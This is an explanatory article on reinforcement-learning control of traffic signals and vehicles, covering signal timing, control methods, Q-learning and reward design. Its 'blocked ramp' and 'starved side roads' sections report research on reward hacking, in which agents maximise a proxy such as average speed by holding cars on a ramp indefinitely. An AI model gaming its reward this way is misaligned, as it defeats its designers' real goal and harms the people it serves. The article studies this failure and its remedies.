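# Reinforcement learning for traffic signals and vehicles: model-free and model-based control

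## Traffic signals, vehicle agents and the two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring the most reward. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals at intersections and to the vehicles that pass through them. Traffic is hard to describe in equations, and in both cases an agent that learns from what it observes seems to spare engineers the work of writing them. Whether it does depends on what counts as a "model" of traffic, and how useful the approach is depends on how well existing signals already work.

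### How a signal works

A phase is a set of traffic movements that have green at the same time. An intersection of a north–south road and an east–west road, with no turning traffic, has two phases. Abdulhai, Pringle and Karakoulas (2003) used this layout for one of the early learning controllers, in *Reinforcement Learning for True Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. Left turns add more phases. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways to pair non-conflicting movements at a four-leg intersection. US engineers usually count the yellow and red that follow a green as part of the phase, as does the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). A cycle is one full round of the phases. The split is the share of the cycle that a phase receives, and the offset is the time between the start of the cycle at one signal and its start at the next.

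A signal shows yellow between two greens, usually followed by a short period of red for everyone, which engineers call all-red or red clearance. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives the length of the yellow on level ground as t + v/(2a) seconds, where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed and a the braking rate. The yellow lasts 3.2 seconds for a reaction time of 1 second, an approach speed of 30 mph (44 feet per second) and braking at 10 feet per second squared. The red clearance is the time a car of length L needs to cross an intersection of width W, which is (W + L)/v, or 1.6 seconds for a 20-foot car and a 50-foot intersection. Each change of phase therefore takes nearly five seconds away from green.

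No controller, learned or otherwise, may shorten the yellow or the red clearance. The Wisconsin edition of the US traffic-control manual, from Wisconsin DOT, forbids varying the yellow from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. It lets a controller lengthen the red clearance when a detector picks up a vehicle about to run the red, but never shorten it. The controller can vary the green, but only between a minimum that gives drivers time to react and pedestrians time to cross, and a maximum that limits the wait on the other road. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) describes a learning controller for a real intersection in Kuwait, where the yellow is fixed at 3 seconds and the agent chooses each green between 15 and 60 seconds.

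### Fixed-time, actuated, adaptive and max-pressure control

Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan. The classic way to calculate one for a single intersection is Webster's method, which Wei and colleagues write in this form:

C = N × L / (1 − V / (3600/h × PHF × u))

Here C is the cycle length, N the number of phases and L the time lost at each phase change. V is the sum of the hourly volumes in the busiest lane of each phase. The headway h is the number of seconds between cars as a queue drains, so 3600/h is the number of vehicles a lane could discharge in an hour of unbroken green. PHF corrects for uneven flow within the peak hour, and u is the fraction of capacity the engineer is willing to use. Suppose the north–south road carries 800 vehicles an hour in its busiest lane and the east–west road 400, with 2-second headways, 5 seconds lost per phase, even flow (PHF = 1) and u = 0.8. The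 cycle length is then 10 / (1 − 1200/1440) = 60 seconds, of which 10 are lost. The engineer divides the other 50 in proportion to volume, giving about 33 to north–south and 17 to east–west.

The 17 seconds may already be too short. Where pedestrians have no push button, the minimum green must cover the walk signal plus the time to clear the road. A 7-second walk signal followed by a 40-foot crossing at 3.5 feet per second takes a little over 18 seconds.

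Along a road with several signals, the offset matters as much as the split. The simplest rule sets the offset to the distance between signals divided by the traffic speed. If the next signal north is 280 metres away and traffic moves at 14 metres per second, its green should start 20 seconds later, so that a group of cars leaving the first signal meets green at the second. This "green wave" works in only one direction. Southbound cars that leave the second signal at the start of its green reach the first signal 40 seconds into its cycle, after its 33-second green has ended. MAXBAND searches for offsets that serve both directions. Both methods require every signal on the road to share one cycle length.

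A single plan cannot suit the whole day, so engineers prepare several. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* suggests at least four plans, for the morning peak, evening peak, daytime off-peak and night. Signals temporarily lose coordination when they switch plans, so each additional plan brings less benefit.

Actuated control uses detectors in the road to adjust the green within preset limits. After the minimum green, each car that crosses the detector extends the green by a "passage time", the time it needs to travel from the detector to the stop line. A car moving at 44 feet per second takes 2.3 seconds to cover the distance from a detector 100 feet back. If no car arrives within the passage time and someone is waiting on the other road, the phase ends (a gap-out). If cars keep coming, the phase ends at the maximum green (a max-out). The timer for the maximum starts when the first conflicting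 vehicle arrives. FHWA notes that a broken detector normally registers a constant stream of cars, so its phase runs to the maximum every time. Heavy congestion has much the same effect, and Abdulhai and colleagues point out that actuated signals then behave almost like fixed-time ones.

Adaptive control continually recomputes signal timings from measured traffic. According to a review by the US National Academies, the two most widely used systems, SCOOT and SCATS, arose because signals may spend most of their time in transition if a city switches timing plans often enough to follow demand. SCOOT came from what is now Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL). TRL's original report, *SCOOT*, describes a central computer that predicts congestion from detector data and adjusts the timings in small, frequent steps. The detectors sit at the exit of the upstream intersection, so the computer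 has data on cars well before they arrive. SCATS, developed in Sydney in 1975, detects cars at the stop line, according to the National Academies, and divides the work between local, regional and supervising controllers. More than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries have SCATS, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are* page.

Researchers disagree about how adaptive these systems are in practice. Talluri, Stang and Weidl (2025), in *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization of Traffic Efficiency*, call SCOOT fully adaptive. Wei and colleagues argue that both systems rely on plans that engineers design by hand, and on loop detectors that many intersections lack or that cities maintain badly. Their evidence includes a downtown intersection in Hangzhou where the cycle length hardly changed all day, but one intersection isn't enough to show how adaptive either system is. According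 to Alsaqabi, a properly calibrated system can reduce travel time by up to 10–20%.

Max-pressure control is newer and much simpler, and comes from packet routing in wireless networks. For each phase, the controller takes the queue waiting to enter the intersection and subtracts the queue on the roads that phase would feed. This difference is called the pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light. If 12 vehicles wait north–south but 10 already stand on the road ahead, the pressure is 2. If 6 wait east–west with an empty road ahead, the pressure is 6, so east–west goes first despite its shorter queue. With turning traffic, the controller also needs the share of drivers who turn each way. It needs no demand forecast and no data from beyond the neighbouring roads.

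Max-pressure provably keeps every queue in the network from growing without limit if any controller could do so. The original proof assumes that queues have no physical length, so it leaves out how a full road blocks the intersection behind it, which happens daily in city centres. Later work has extended the theory to more realistic traffic flow, and detailed simulations also favour the method. Max-pressure is a difficult baseline for learning agents to beat because it responds to traffic in real time without training.

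### Agents in vehicles

An agent can also control a vehicle. A self-driving agent observes the road and nearby traffic, chooses steering and acceleration, and is rewarded for a safe and prompt trip. It responds to other vehicles mainly to avoid hitting them or getting stuck behind them. A flow-controlling agent sets its vehicle's speed to benefit the surrounding traffic, so its reward depends on delay or fuel use across many vehicles. At the two-road intersection, a self-driving agent has to decide whether to brake for a yellow light, while a flow-controlling agent might slow down well upstream so that its vehicle and the ones behind it arrive on green without stopping.

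Signal and vehicle agents can work together. Alsaqabi describes a design by Berbar and colleagues in which one agent adjusts the speeds of approaching platoons (groups of connected vehicles travelling together) to save fuel, while another sets the signal phases to reduce delay. Such schemes need enough connected vehicles on the road, so Alsaqabi relied on fixed roadside sensors instead.

### The signal as a decision problem

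To train an agent, an engineer first describes the task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible states; the possible actions; a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward R(s, a, s′). Abdulhai and colleagues defined the state of their intersection as the four queue lengths and the time since the last phase change. The agent chose once a second whether to keep the current phase or change it, except near the start and end of a fixed cycle. The reward was a penalty that grew with the delay vehicles had accumulated since the last decision.

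"Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that would help predict the future. Queue lengths do not quite meet that standard, because identical queues can develop differently if a platoon has just left the upstream signal in one case but not the other. Practitioners generally assume the property anyway, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return is

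G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its size decides how far ahead the agent plans. Alsaqabi used 0.995, at which a reward loses half its weight after about 138 decisions. Each decision covers at least 18 seconds (15 of green and 3 of yellow), so queues more than 40 minutes away still matter. At γ = 0.9 the same halving takes about seven decisions.

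The Bellman equation links the value of a decision now to the value of the decisions that follow. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best action ever after. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

Suppose that east–west has green with 2 cars queued while 8 wait north–south. The agent decides every 10 seconds, and the reward is minus the number of cars still queued at the end of that time. If it keeps the phase, the east–west queue empties and 2 more cars join the north–south queue, leaving 10 cars and a reward of −10. If it changes, yellow and red clearance take up half of the 10 seconds. About 2 cars leave the north–south queue, 2 join it and 1 joins the east–west queue, leaving 11 cars and a reward of −11.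 Keeping the phase gives the better immediate reward, but changing leaves the long queue moving and so leads to a more valuable state. Suppose the best return from the next state is −55 after changing and −70 after keeping. With γ = 0.9, the total return is −11 − 49.5 = −60.5 for changing and −10 − 63 = −73 for keeping, so the agent should change. With random arrivals, the sum in the equation averages over the queues that might result.

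### Model-free and model-based learners

The transition function T is the difficulty, because the agent isn't given the probability of each next set of queues. A model-based learner predicts the next state and reward with a model that is either supplied or learned from data. It uses the predictions to train or to compare actions before taking one. A model-free learner has no such model, so it acts, observes the queues that follow, and uses that single outcome in place of the sum over all possible outcomes. Q-learning, the method Abdulhai and colleagues used, adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly after each outcome. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly.

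Both kinds of learner were applied early to signal control. Thorpe and Anderson applied SARSA, a model-free relative of Q-learning, to traffic lights in 1996. In 2000, Wiering introduced a model-based method for networks of signals, which learned its model from the movements of individual cars. In 2003, Abdulhai and colleagues tested Q-learning on their single simulated intersection. It roughly matched a fixed-time plan in steady traffic, and when flows varied, it reduced delay to 38–44% of the delay under the plan. The number of possible traffic states made it hard to go further. Four queues of 0 to 30 cars have 923,521 combinations, even without counting the phase time, and most of them seldom occur. Abdulhai and colleagues stored their estimates in a structure that let similar queues share values, so that 23 and 24 cars were treated as nearly the same. From the mid-2010s, researchers used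 deep neural networks for this instead. Alsaqabi credits Li and colleagues with one of the first such controllers, and van der Pol and Oliehoek combined deep Q-learning with a method for coordinating several intersections.

### Three things called a model

Papers on traffic control use the word "model" for at least three different things. One is a traffic engineer's equations, such as Webster's formula, which holds for cars arriving at a uniform rate, or the formulas that some adaptive systems use to predict how a platoon spreads out between signals. Another is a simulator such as SUMO, a program that moves each vehicle second by second under rules for following the car in front and changing lanes. People write and calibrate both, so both are hand-built models. A learned model, by contrast, is a predictor of the next state and reward that a program has fitted to the agent's own data. (To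 add to the confusion, Wei and colleagues at one point use "model" for the controller itself, the function that turns traffic data into a signal plan.)

A model-free agent has no internal predictor, but its experience can come from either real traffic or a simulator. Papers in this field often confuse these two points. Abdulhai and colleagues write that Q-learning "does not require a prespecified model of the environment". They make a fair case that this is an advantage, since streets have different driveways and side roads, and no general formula for how platoons spread can fit them all. Yet their agent learned from simulated cars that arrived at random at rates the researchers had chosen, and they expected to train future agents on a simulator before installing them. Alsaqabi likewise presents reinforcement learning as working "without reliance on explicit traffic models", but trained the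 Kuwait controller entirely in the traffic simulator SUMO.

The simulation used real traffic counts from sensors at the intersection and a road layout from OpenStreetMap, but the drivers' behaviour was not based on measurements. Alsaqabi acknowledges that queues discharged at a rate set by SUMO's defaults, nobody checked the turning shares against observed turns, every vehicle was a passenger car, and no driver ran a red light.

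The discharge rate alone can matter a good deal. In the Webster example, a 2-second headway lets about 17 cars through in a 33-second green, while about 13 arrive per cycle. If real drivers leave 2.4 seconds between cars, only 14 get through, and the road runs at 96% of capacity instead of 80%. An engineer who puts the wrong headway into the formula gets a poor plan. An agent trained in a simulator with the same error learns to expect queues to clear faster than they do, and nobody can find the headway by reading its policy. Alsaqabi tested the controller with demand 15% higher and lower, and on weekend traffic after weekday training, and its performance held up. Those tests varied the number and timing of cars but kept the same rules for how simulated drivers behave.

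Agents need so much experience that training them on the street instead of in a simulator, though possible in principle, is unattractive. The Q-learning agent of Abdulhai and colleagues needed 200 to 400 training episodes to become reasonably stable, each a two-hour peak period. At one such peak a day, drivers would spend 200 to 400 days with an agent that was still learning. Alsaqabi's agent trained for 500,000 steps. If each step is one green and its yellow, that is at least 104 days of round-the-clock traffic at a single intersection.

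A model-free agent can correct errors it learned from its simulator if it keeps learning after installation, because its updates work equally well on real and simulated queues. Abdulhai and colleagues planned for this, with exploration cautious enough not to seem obviously wrong to drivers. Alsaqabi's policy, like any policy frozen after training, is not corrected in this way, so an error in the simulated drivers would continue to affect the controller until someone retrained it.

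## Deciding what the agent observes, controls and is rewarded for

A badly chosen task can produce a bad controller, just as an inaccurate simulator can. Before training starts, an engineer has to choose the state, the actions and the reward. Even in a perfect simulator, an agent will run an intersection poorly if it cannot detect a waiting car, cannot give it a green light, or gains no reward by doing so.

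### State

Queue length is the most common state element in the work Wei and colleagues surveyed. It is compact and closely tied to delay, but researchers measure it differently. Some count a car as queued when its speed drops below 0.1 m/s, others when its position stops changing. Definitions of waiting time vary even more, because some researchers measure it from when the car last moved and others from when it entered the network. If every movement resets the waiting time, a driver who has queued for three minutes but crept forward ten seconds ago is recorded as having waited ten seconds.

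Queue lengths leave out cars that are still moving. A count of all vehicles in each lane includes them. A grid of positions, with 1 for an occupied stretch of road and 0 for an empty one, also shows whether a platoon is about to arrive. Such a grid can contain thousands of numbers, and Wei and colleagues warn that agents then need far more training and do not necessarily perform better. The state also needs to include the current phase, because the best action for the same queues depends on which road already has green.

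The available sensors limit what the agent can observe. A loop detector registers cars as they pass over it, so it measures flow well but is poor at measuring queues. Cameras can count the waiting cars in each lane and measure speeds. Connected vehicles and navigation apps report positions, but only for participating vehicles. Li, Zeng and Yu put that share at 10–30% of traffic in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025). At 20%, a controller that relies only on these reports would miss a lone car on a side road four times out of five.

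Longer queues are easier to infer from a sample. Li and colleagues estimate them from the travel times of cars that pass the upstream signal on green and drive on to the next. When more cars are already queued there, more of the new arrivals are caught by the red and the average trip takes longer. In their experiments, however, they calculated queues from every simulated vehicle, so the results include no estimation error. The state of Alsaqabi's Kuwait controller consists of the number of halted cars and the accumulated waiting time in each lane, plus the current phase and how long it has been active, but the sensors at the site supply only total counts. A real installation would need cameras or some way of estimating the rest.

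### Action

Signal agents differ in the actions they can take. An agent that keeps or switches the current phase has only two options at each decision, and drivers see the phases in a familiar order. An agent that can choose any phase next can skip an empty left-turn lane, but an irregular order is harder to coordinate with neighbouring signals. An agent that sets the duration of each green, like Alsaqabi's, makes fewer decisions, but if it commits to 60 seconds and the queue clears in 20, the other 40 seconds are wasted.

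Adjusting the split within a fixed cycle preserves the offsets that green waves depend on, but slows the response. It also suits a single agent that controls many signals. At each step, Li and colleagues' agent picks one intersection and moves its split up or down by a fixed amount, or leaves it alone. With nine intersections, the agent has 27 possible actions, compared with 3⁹ = 19,683 if it adjusted all nine at once.

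How often the agent may switch matters as much as what it may choose. In *LightSim*, which presents a fast traffic simulator for training signal agents, Su and Deng (2026) put the time lost in each switch at 7 seconds: 3 of yellow, 2 of all-red and 2 while the first drivers start moving. With a minimum green of 5 seconds, a controller that switches at every opportunity gives useful green for only 5/12, or 42%, of the time. When Su and Deng added the start-up time and random arrivals to their simulator, average delay under max-pressure control with that 5-second minimum rose from 1.1 to 40.7 seconds. With a 15-second minimum it was 0.5 seconds. An agent trained in a simulator where switching loses little time can easily learn to switch phases too often.

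### Reward

Travel time matters to drivers but makes a poor reward. A signal controller seldom has access to a car's destination, so it can't measure the trip until the car arrives. By then the car may have passed several signals, each of which has made several decisions, so it is hard to tell how much any one decision affected the trip. Wei and colleagues add that travel time depends on factors that signals don't control, such as how fast a driver goes on an open road.

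Instead of waiting for vehicles to finish their trips, the agent can receive a penalty every second equal to the number of vehicles on the road. These penalties add up to total travel time, since 20 vehicles on the road for one second add 20 seconds of travel. Penalising the number of queued vehicles does nearly the same, except that it ignores moving vehicles. The queue is easier to measure, but if "queued" means slower than 0.1 m/s, a car crawling at 0.2 m/s adds no penalty.

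Delay, the difference between actual and free-flow travel time, accounts for slow-moving cars as well as stopped ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a reward that divides each vehicle's delay by the largest delay expected at the intersection. A simulator tracks every vehicle, so it can provide these delays immediately, but few real intersections can.

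Throughput, the number of vehicles served, is easy to count but often nearly useless for judging signal control, because every car gets through eventually unless the intersection is overloaded. In Alsaqabi's tests, fixed-time, actuated and learned control all served about 36,225 vehicles a day, although average delay ranged from 27 to 51 seconds. The full reward combined throughput with penalties for queues and waiting, and produced an average delay of 27.8 seconds across three levels of demand. Removing the waiting penalty raised delay to 30.7 seconds, and removing the queue penalty instead raised it to 32.7. An agent rewarded only for throughput averaged 76.6 seconds, compared with 49.1 for the fixed-time plan. This may be partly because the agent collects its reward once per green, so longer greens, which let more cars through, earn more per decision.

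A reward based on pressure, the quantity behind max-pressure control, discourages the agent from sending cars into a road that is already full. Su and Deng trained the same learner with each of four rewards and scored each version on accumulated queues. The pressure reward did best, with a penalty of 16,762, against 25,099 for both the queue and delay rewards and 41,435 for throughput. Surprisingly, pressure beat the queue reward even though the score measured queues. The test used one intersection and a short training run, so the result is better evidence of which reward is easy to learn from than of which sets the better goal.

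The difference between an easy reward and a good goal is clearest with waiting time. Let w be the total waiting time of the cars at the intersection. The reward can be −w after each decision, or the reduction in w since the previous one. Wei and colleagues leave open which is better. Over an endless run, though, the two are closely related:

Σ γᵗ⁻¹(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ) = w₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹wₜ

where both sums start at t = 1. The agent can't change the starting value w₀, so both rewards have the same best policy. In practice they can give very different results. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained otherwise identical agents on four rewards at a simulated two-phase intersection:

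| Reward | Waiting (s) | Average queue | Vehicles served | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 |
| Reduction in waiting time | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 |
| Queue length | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 |

The agent with the plain waiting-time reward failed to learn, presumably because a running total mostly reflects earlier decisions and hides the effect of the latest one. Yet it has the shortest average travel time in the table. Mundane and colleagues do not explain this, but the average probably covers only completed trips, which would leave out cars stuck in the queue.

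Many designers define the reward as a weighted sum of several measures. Wei and colleagues object that such a sum isn't guaranteed to correspond to travel time, that small changes in the weights can produce very different controllers, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights.

### The same choices for a vehicle

A driving agent's state can be raw camera images and laser scans, or a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds from a separate perception system. Raw input keeps details such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road, but the agent has to learn to interpret it as well as to drive, and the simulator has to produce realistic images. A list is small and easy to simulate, but the agent can't react to anything the perception system has missed.

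The agent can control a car by setting its acceleration and steering many times a second, or by proposing a path for a conventional controller to follow. Direct control allows quick reactions but can make the ride jerky. A path is slower to change, but other software can check it for collisions before the car follows it.

The reward usually has terms for progress, collisions, comfort and traffic rules. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these aims conflict and that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. Even two terms are hard to balance. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 100 for a collision. A 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, so driving scores better than staying parked even if nine trips in ten end in a crash. With a penalty of 10,000, driving still scores better as long as the agent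 crashes less than once every 1,000 kilometres, which would be a terrible record for a human driver. With a much larger penalty, an agent that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to set off.

Published rewards often contain such mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies eight simple sanity checks to rewards from earlier driving research and finds flaws in nearly all of them.

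### The blocked ramp

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on its training reward, a proxy for the true reward, but does badly at what the designer wanted. Average speed is a plausible proxy for short travel times, but it can fail badly where a ramp joins a highway.

Suppose ten cars are on the highway and five are on the ramp. If the five merge, all fifteen slow to 20 m/s. If they stay stopped, the highway cars continue at 33 m/s, and the average over all fifteen is 330/15 = 22 m/s. An agent that maximises average speed therefore keeps the ramp cars waiting indefinitely. An agent that minimises total commute time lets them merge. Over a kilometre of highway, the fifteen merged cars take 50 seconds each, or 750 in total. With the ramp blocked, the ten highway cars take only 303 seconds in total, but the five stopped cars add five seconds every second, so the total passes 750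 after about 90 seconds.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated traffic in which a standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars and an agent set the acceleration of a few automated ones. The agent observed the positions and speeds of its own cars and of those directly ahead and behind. The goal was short commutes without much acceleration, but the agent was rewarded for average speed. They trained neural networks of many sizes with this reward. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised average speed but also sharply increased commute times. The change in behaviour came suddenly at a certain network size.

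The study covered nine flawed rewards across four tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine led to poor results on the true goal, four of them through a sudden shift. Three of those four were traffic rewards: one used average speed in place of commute time, one measured speed only near the merge, and one penalized lane changes too little. Penalizing acceleration too little did no harm. Agents with finer control over acceleration also did worse on the true goal while scoring about the same on the proxy, so model size was not the only factor.

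Sudden shifts are hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, they tested 23 policies, seven of them bad. Their best detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71% of the time. Two others did so 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping the network small is hardly a practical defence either, since the trusted policy in this test had a single layer of four units, while the signal agents of Mundane and colleagues have two layers of 64.

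Later research has looked for ways to train safely on an imperfect reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Under that policy, average speed and commute time do go together, which is why a designer would pick speed in the first place. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between proxy and goal in the same merging task, but they measured it on their own learning agents. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where optimising a correlated proxy gives a worse true result than the base policy. Their remedy is to maximise

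J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J is the return of policy π under the proxy reward R̃, and μ records how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action. The χ² term grows as the agent strays into situations that are rare under the base policy, such as cars parked on a ramp. The weaker the correlation between proxy and goal, the larger λ has to be. The method improved the true result in every environment they tested.

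Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. The designer still has to guess the correlation, because the true reward is unknown, and the guarantee covers only situations that the base policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects the reward to match the preferences of people who compare recorded runs, and these people would object to the blocked ramp if they saw it.

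For traffic, a simpler fix is often to subtract one point per second for every vehicle present. Holding five cars on a ramp then lowers the agent's reward by five points a second until they arrive. The count has to include vehicles waiting to enter the simulated road, or the agent can improve its score by keeping them out.

The signal agent that Mundane and colleagues trained on average speed did not block a road, and it served the most vehicles of the four agents. But its waiting time was nearly four times that of the agent trained on reductions in waiting. A few stationary vehicles barely lower the average speed of all vehicles.

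### Starved side roads

A penalty on the total queue has a similar weakness. Suppose a main road carries 1,440 vehicles an hour in a lane that can discharge 1,800, and a single car waits on the side road. Serving that car stops the main road for 15 seconds: five to change phase, five of green for the side road and five to change back. Six cars queue on the main road in that time, and with so little spare capacity, the queue takes another minute to clear. The main-road drivers wait a total of 225 seconds, while holding the side-road car at red adds only one second of waiting per second.

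Whether the agent ever serves that car depends on the discount factor γ. With one decision every 10 seconds, the discounted penalty for leaving it there forever is 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000 at γ = 0.995. The discounted penalty for the main-road delay is about 175 and 220, respectively. The agent therefore leaves the driver at the red light indefinitely at γ = 0.9, which engineers call starvation, and serves the car at once at γ = 0.995. A higher γ doesn't help when demand exceeds capacity, because the total queue then shrinks fastest if the road with the most lanes keeps its green. Max-pressure control based on queues can also starve a lone car, because one car seldom outweighs the queue on a busy main road.

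The usual remedy is to give long waits more weight in the reward. Ten drivers who wait 10 seconds each add up to the same total as one driver who waits 100 seconds, but if each wait is squared, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000. Other designs penalise the longest delay or the variation between waits, according to the overview in *FairSCOSCA* (2026). These rewards work only if the state includes waiting times, because an agent that observes only queue lengths can't distinguish a car that has just arrived from one that has waited five minutes. Engineers can also cap the red time outside the reward, as one of the safety limits on phases.

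Making signals fairer need not raise the average wait much. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test on an eight-lane intersection with a reward that gives the most weight to the worst-off lanes. Waits became much more even between lanes, while the average rose only 1.5%, from 420.72 to 427.05 simulator steps. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) describes a harder case, with steady traffic on the main road and bursts on the side road. A rule that holds the green while enough cars approach let more main-road drivers through without stopping, but left some side-road drivers with extreme waits. The fair agent avoided these extreme waits, and max-pressure did about as well on the side road.

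Average delay can hide all this, so researchers also report the longest waits. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) uses the 99th percentile of waits and the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. Measures like these still miss anyone the sensors don't count. Of 44 studies reviewed in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), only two had a reward that considered anyone other than vehicle users, such as pedestrians.

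## Training a signal controller without a model

Once an engineer has defined the state, actions and reward, the agent must learn which action is best in each state. A model-free learner does this by trying actions and recording the rewards that follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, Noaeen, Naik and colleagues review 160 studies published up to March 2020 and describe Q-learning as one of the most used and most successful methods.

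### Q-learning by hand

The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, based on the reward just received and the highest current estimate for the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

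Take a signal with only two states. In state A the longer queue faces red, and in state B it faces green. The agent can keep the phase or switch it. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and all four values start at 0. The agent observes three transitions:

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keep | −8 | A | 0 + 0.5 × (−8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | −4 |
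| A, switch | −6 | B | 0 + 0.5 × (−6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | −3 |
| B, keep | −2 | B | 0 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | −1 |

In state A the agent now sensibly prefers to switch, since −3 is better than −4. In state B it has never tried switching, so that value is still 0, which is higher than the −1 for keeping. The agent will therefore turn the light red the next time the longer queue has green. Every reward here is a penalty, so a starting value of 0 is better than anything the agent can receive, and each untried action looks like the best one.

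Suppose the agent switches the signal in state B, receives −9 and lands in state A. The value of switching becomes 0.5 × (−9 + 0.9 × (−3)) = −5.85. This one bad decision corrects the error, and the agent keeps the green in state B from then on. The other estimates are still rough because the agent has used each transition only once. A model-based learner can learn more from the same three transitions.

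### What exploration costs on a real road

When the agent tries a bad action to learn its value, it delays no one in a simulator, but on a street it delays real drivers. If the agent decides every 10 seconds and each change takes 5 seconds, switching away from the longer queue and straight back again takes 15 seconds of green from that queue. With 20 cars waiting, that adds up to 300 seconds of extra delay, and the agent gets a better estimate of the value of one action in one state.

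The agent can't stop experimenting after a few trials either. Q-learning is only sure to settle on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks over time. A common way to keep exploring is an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise picks the action the agent currently rates best. With one random choice in ten, a signal that decides 360 times an hour makes 36 random choices. Half of them match what the agent would have done anyway. If a third of the other 18 take the green from a 20-car queue, drivers lose a combined half hour for every hour the agent runs.

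A softmax policy explores more gently by choosing actions with higher estimated values more often, so the agent seldom repeats one that has gone badly. This helps little at the start of training, when the agent has no useful estimates. Minimum green times and fixed yellow times keep the agent's experiments legal, but it can still choose a very poor phase.

### The 2003 experiment

Abdulhai and colleagues tried both kinds of exploration on a simulated intersection of two two-lane roads. Each two-hour training episode contained 144 signal cycles of 50 seconds. The agent could choose once a second, from 10 seconds into each cycle until 10 seconds before its end, so it made at most about 30 choices per cycle. It trained for 200 to 400 episodes, which allowed at most about 0.9 million choices over 200 episodes and 1.7 million over 400.

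Deciding every second makes exploration awkward. If one choice in ten is random and half of the random choices are changes, the signal has a 5% chance of changing at random each second, and 64% of phases would end that way within 20 seconds. Abdulhai and colleagues had to modify the random choices so that changes did not cluster in the first few seconds of a phase. Their softmax version began by choosing entirely at random and gradually moved to choosing the best action 90% of the time, but only in states it had already visited at least 35 to 50 times.

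They compared the agent with a fixed-time plan under three traffic profiles, in sets of 50 test episodes. With equal flows on all approaches, the two were statistically indistinguishable after the first 50 training episodes. With a constant ratio between main-road and side-road traffic, the agent was slightly but significantly better after 300 to 400 training episodes. With more variable flows, delay fell to 38–44% of its level under the fixed-time plan, and the agent outperformed the plan in nearly every test episode.

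The last result is less impressive than it looks because the plan used constant phase times based on peak-hour flows and could not follow traffic that changed during the two hours. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test an actuated signal because they expected it to behave much like the fixed plan in heavy congestion. The agent was also sensitive to its settings. Delay rose significantly when they doubled the cycle length, and by 5–10% when they limited the difference between successive phases to 6 seconds.

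### Deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the stored table with a neural network that takes the state as input and produces one value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. The network can estimate values for queues it has never met, but it is also easier to destabilise than a table, and DQN has two devices to prevent this.

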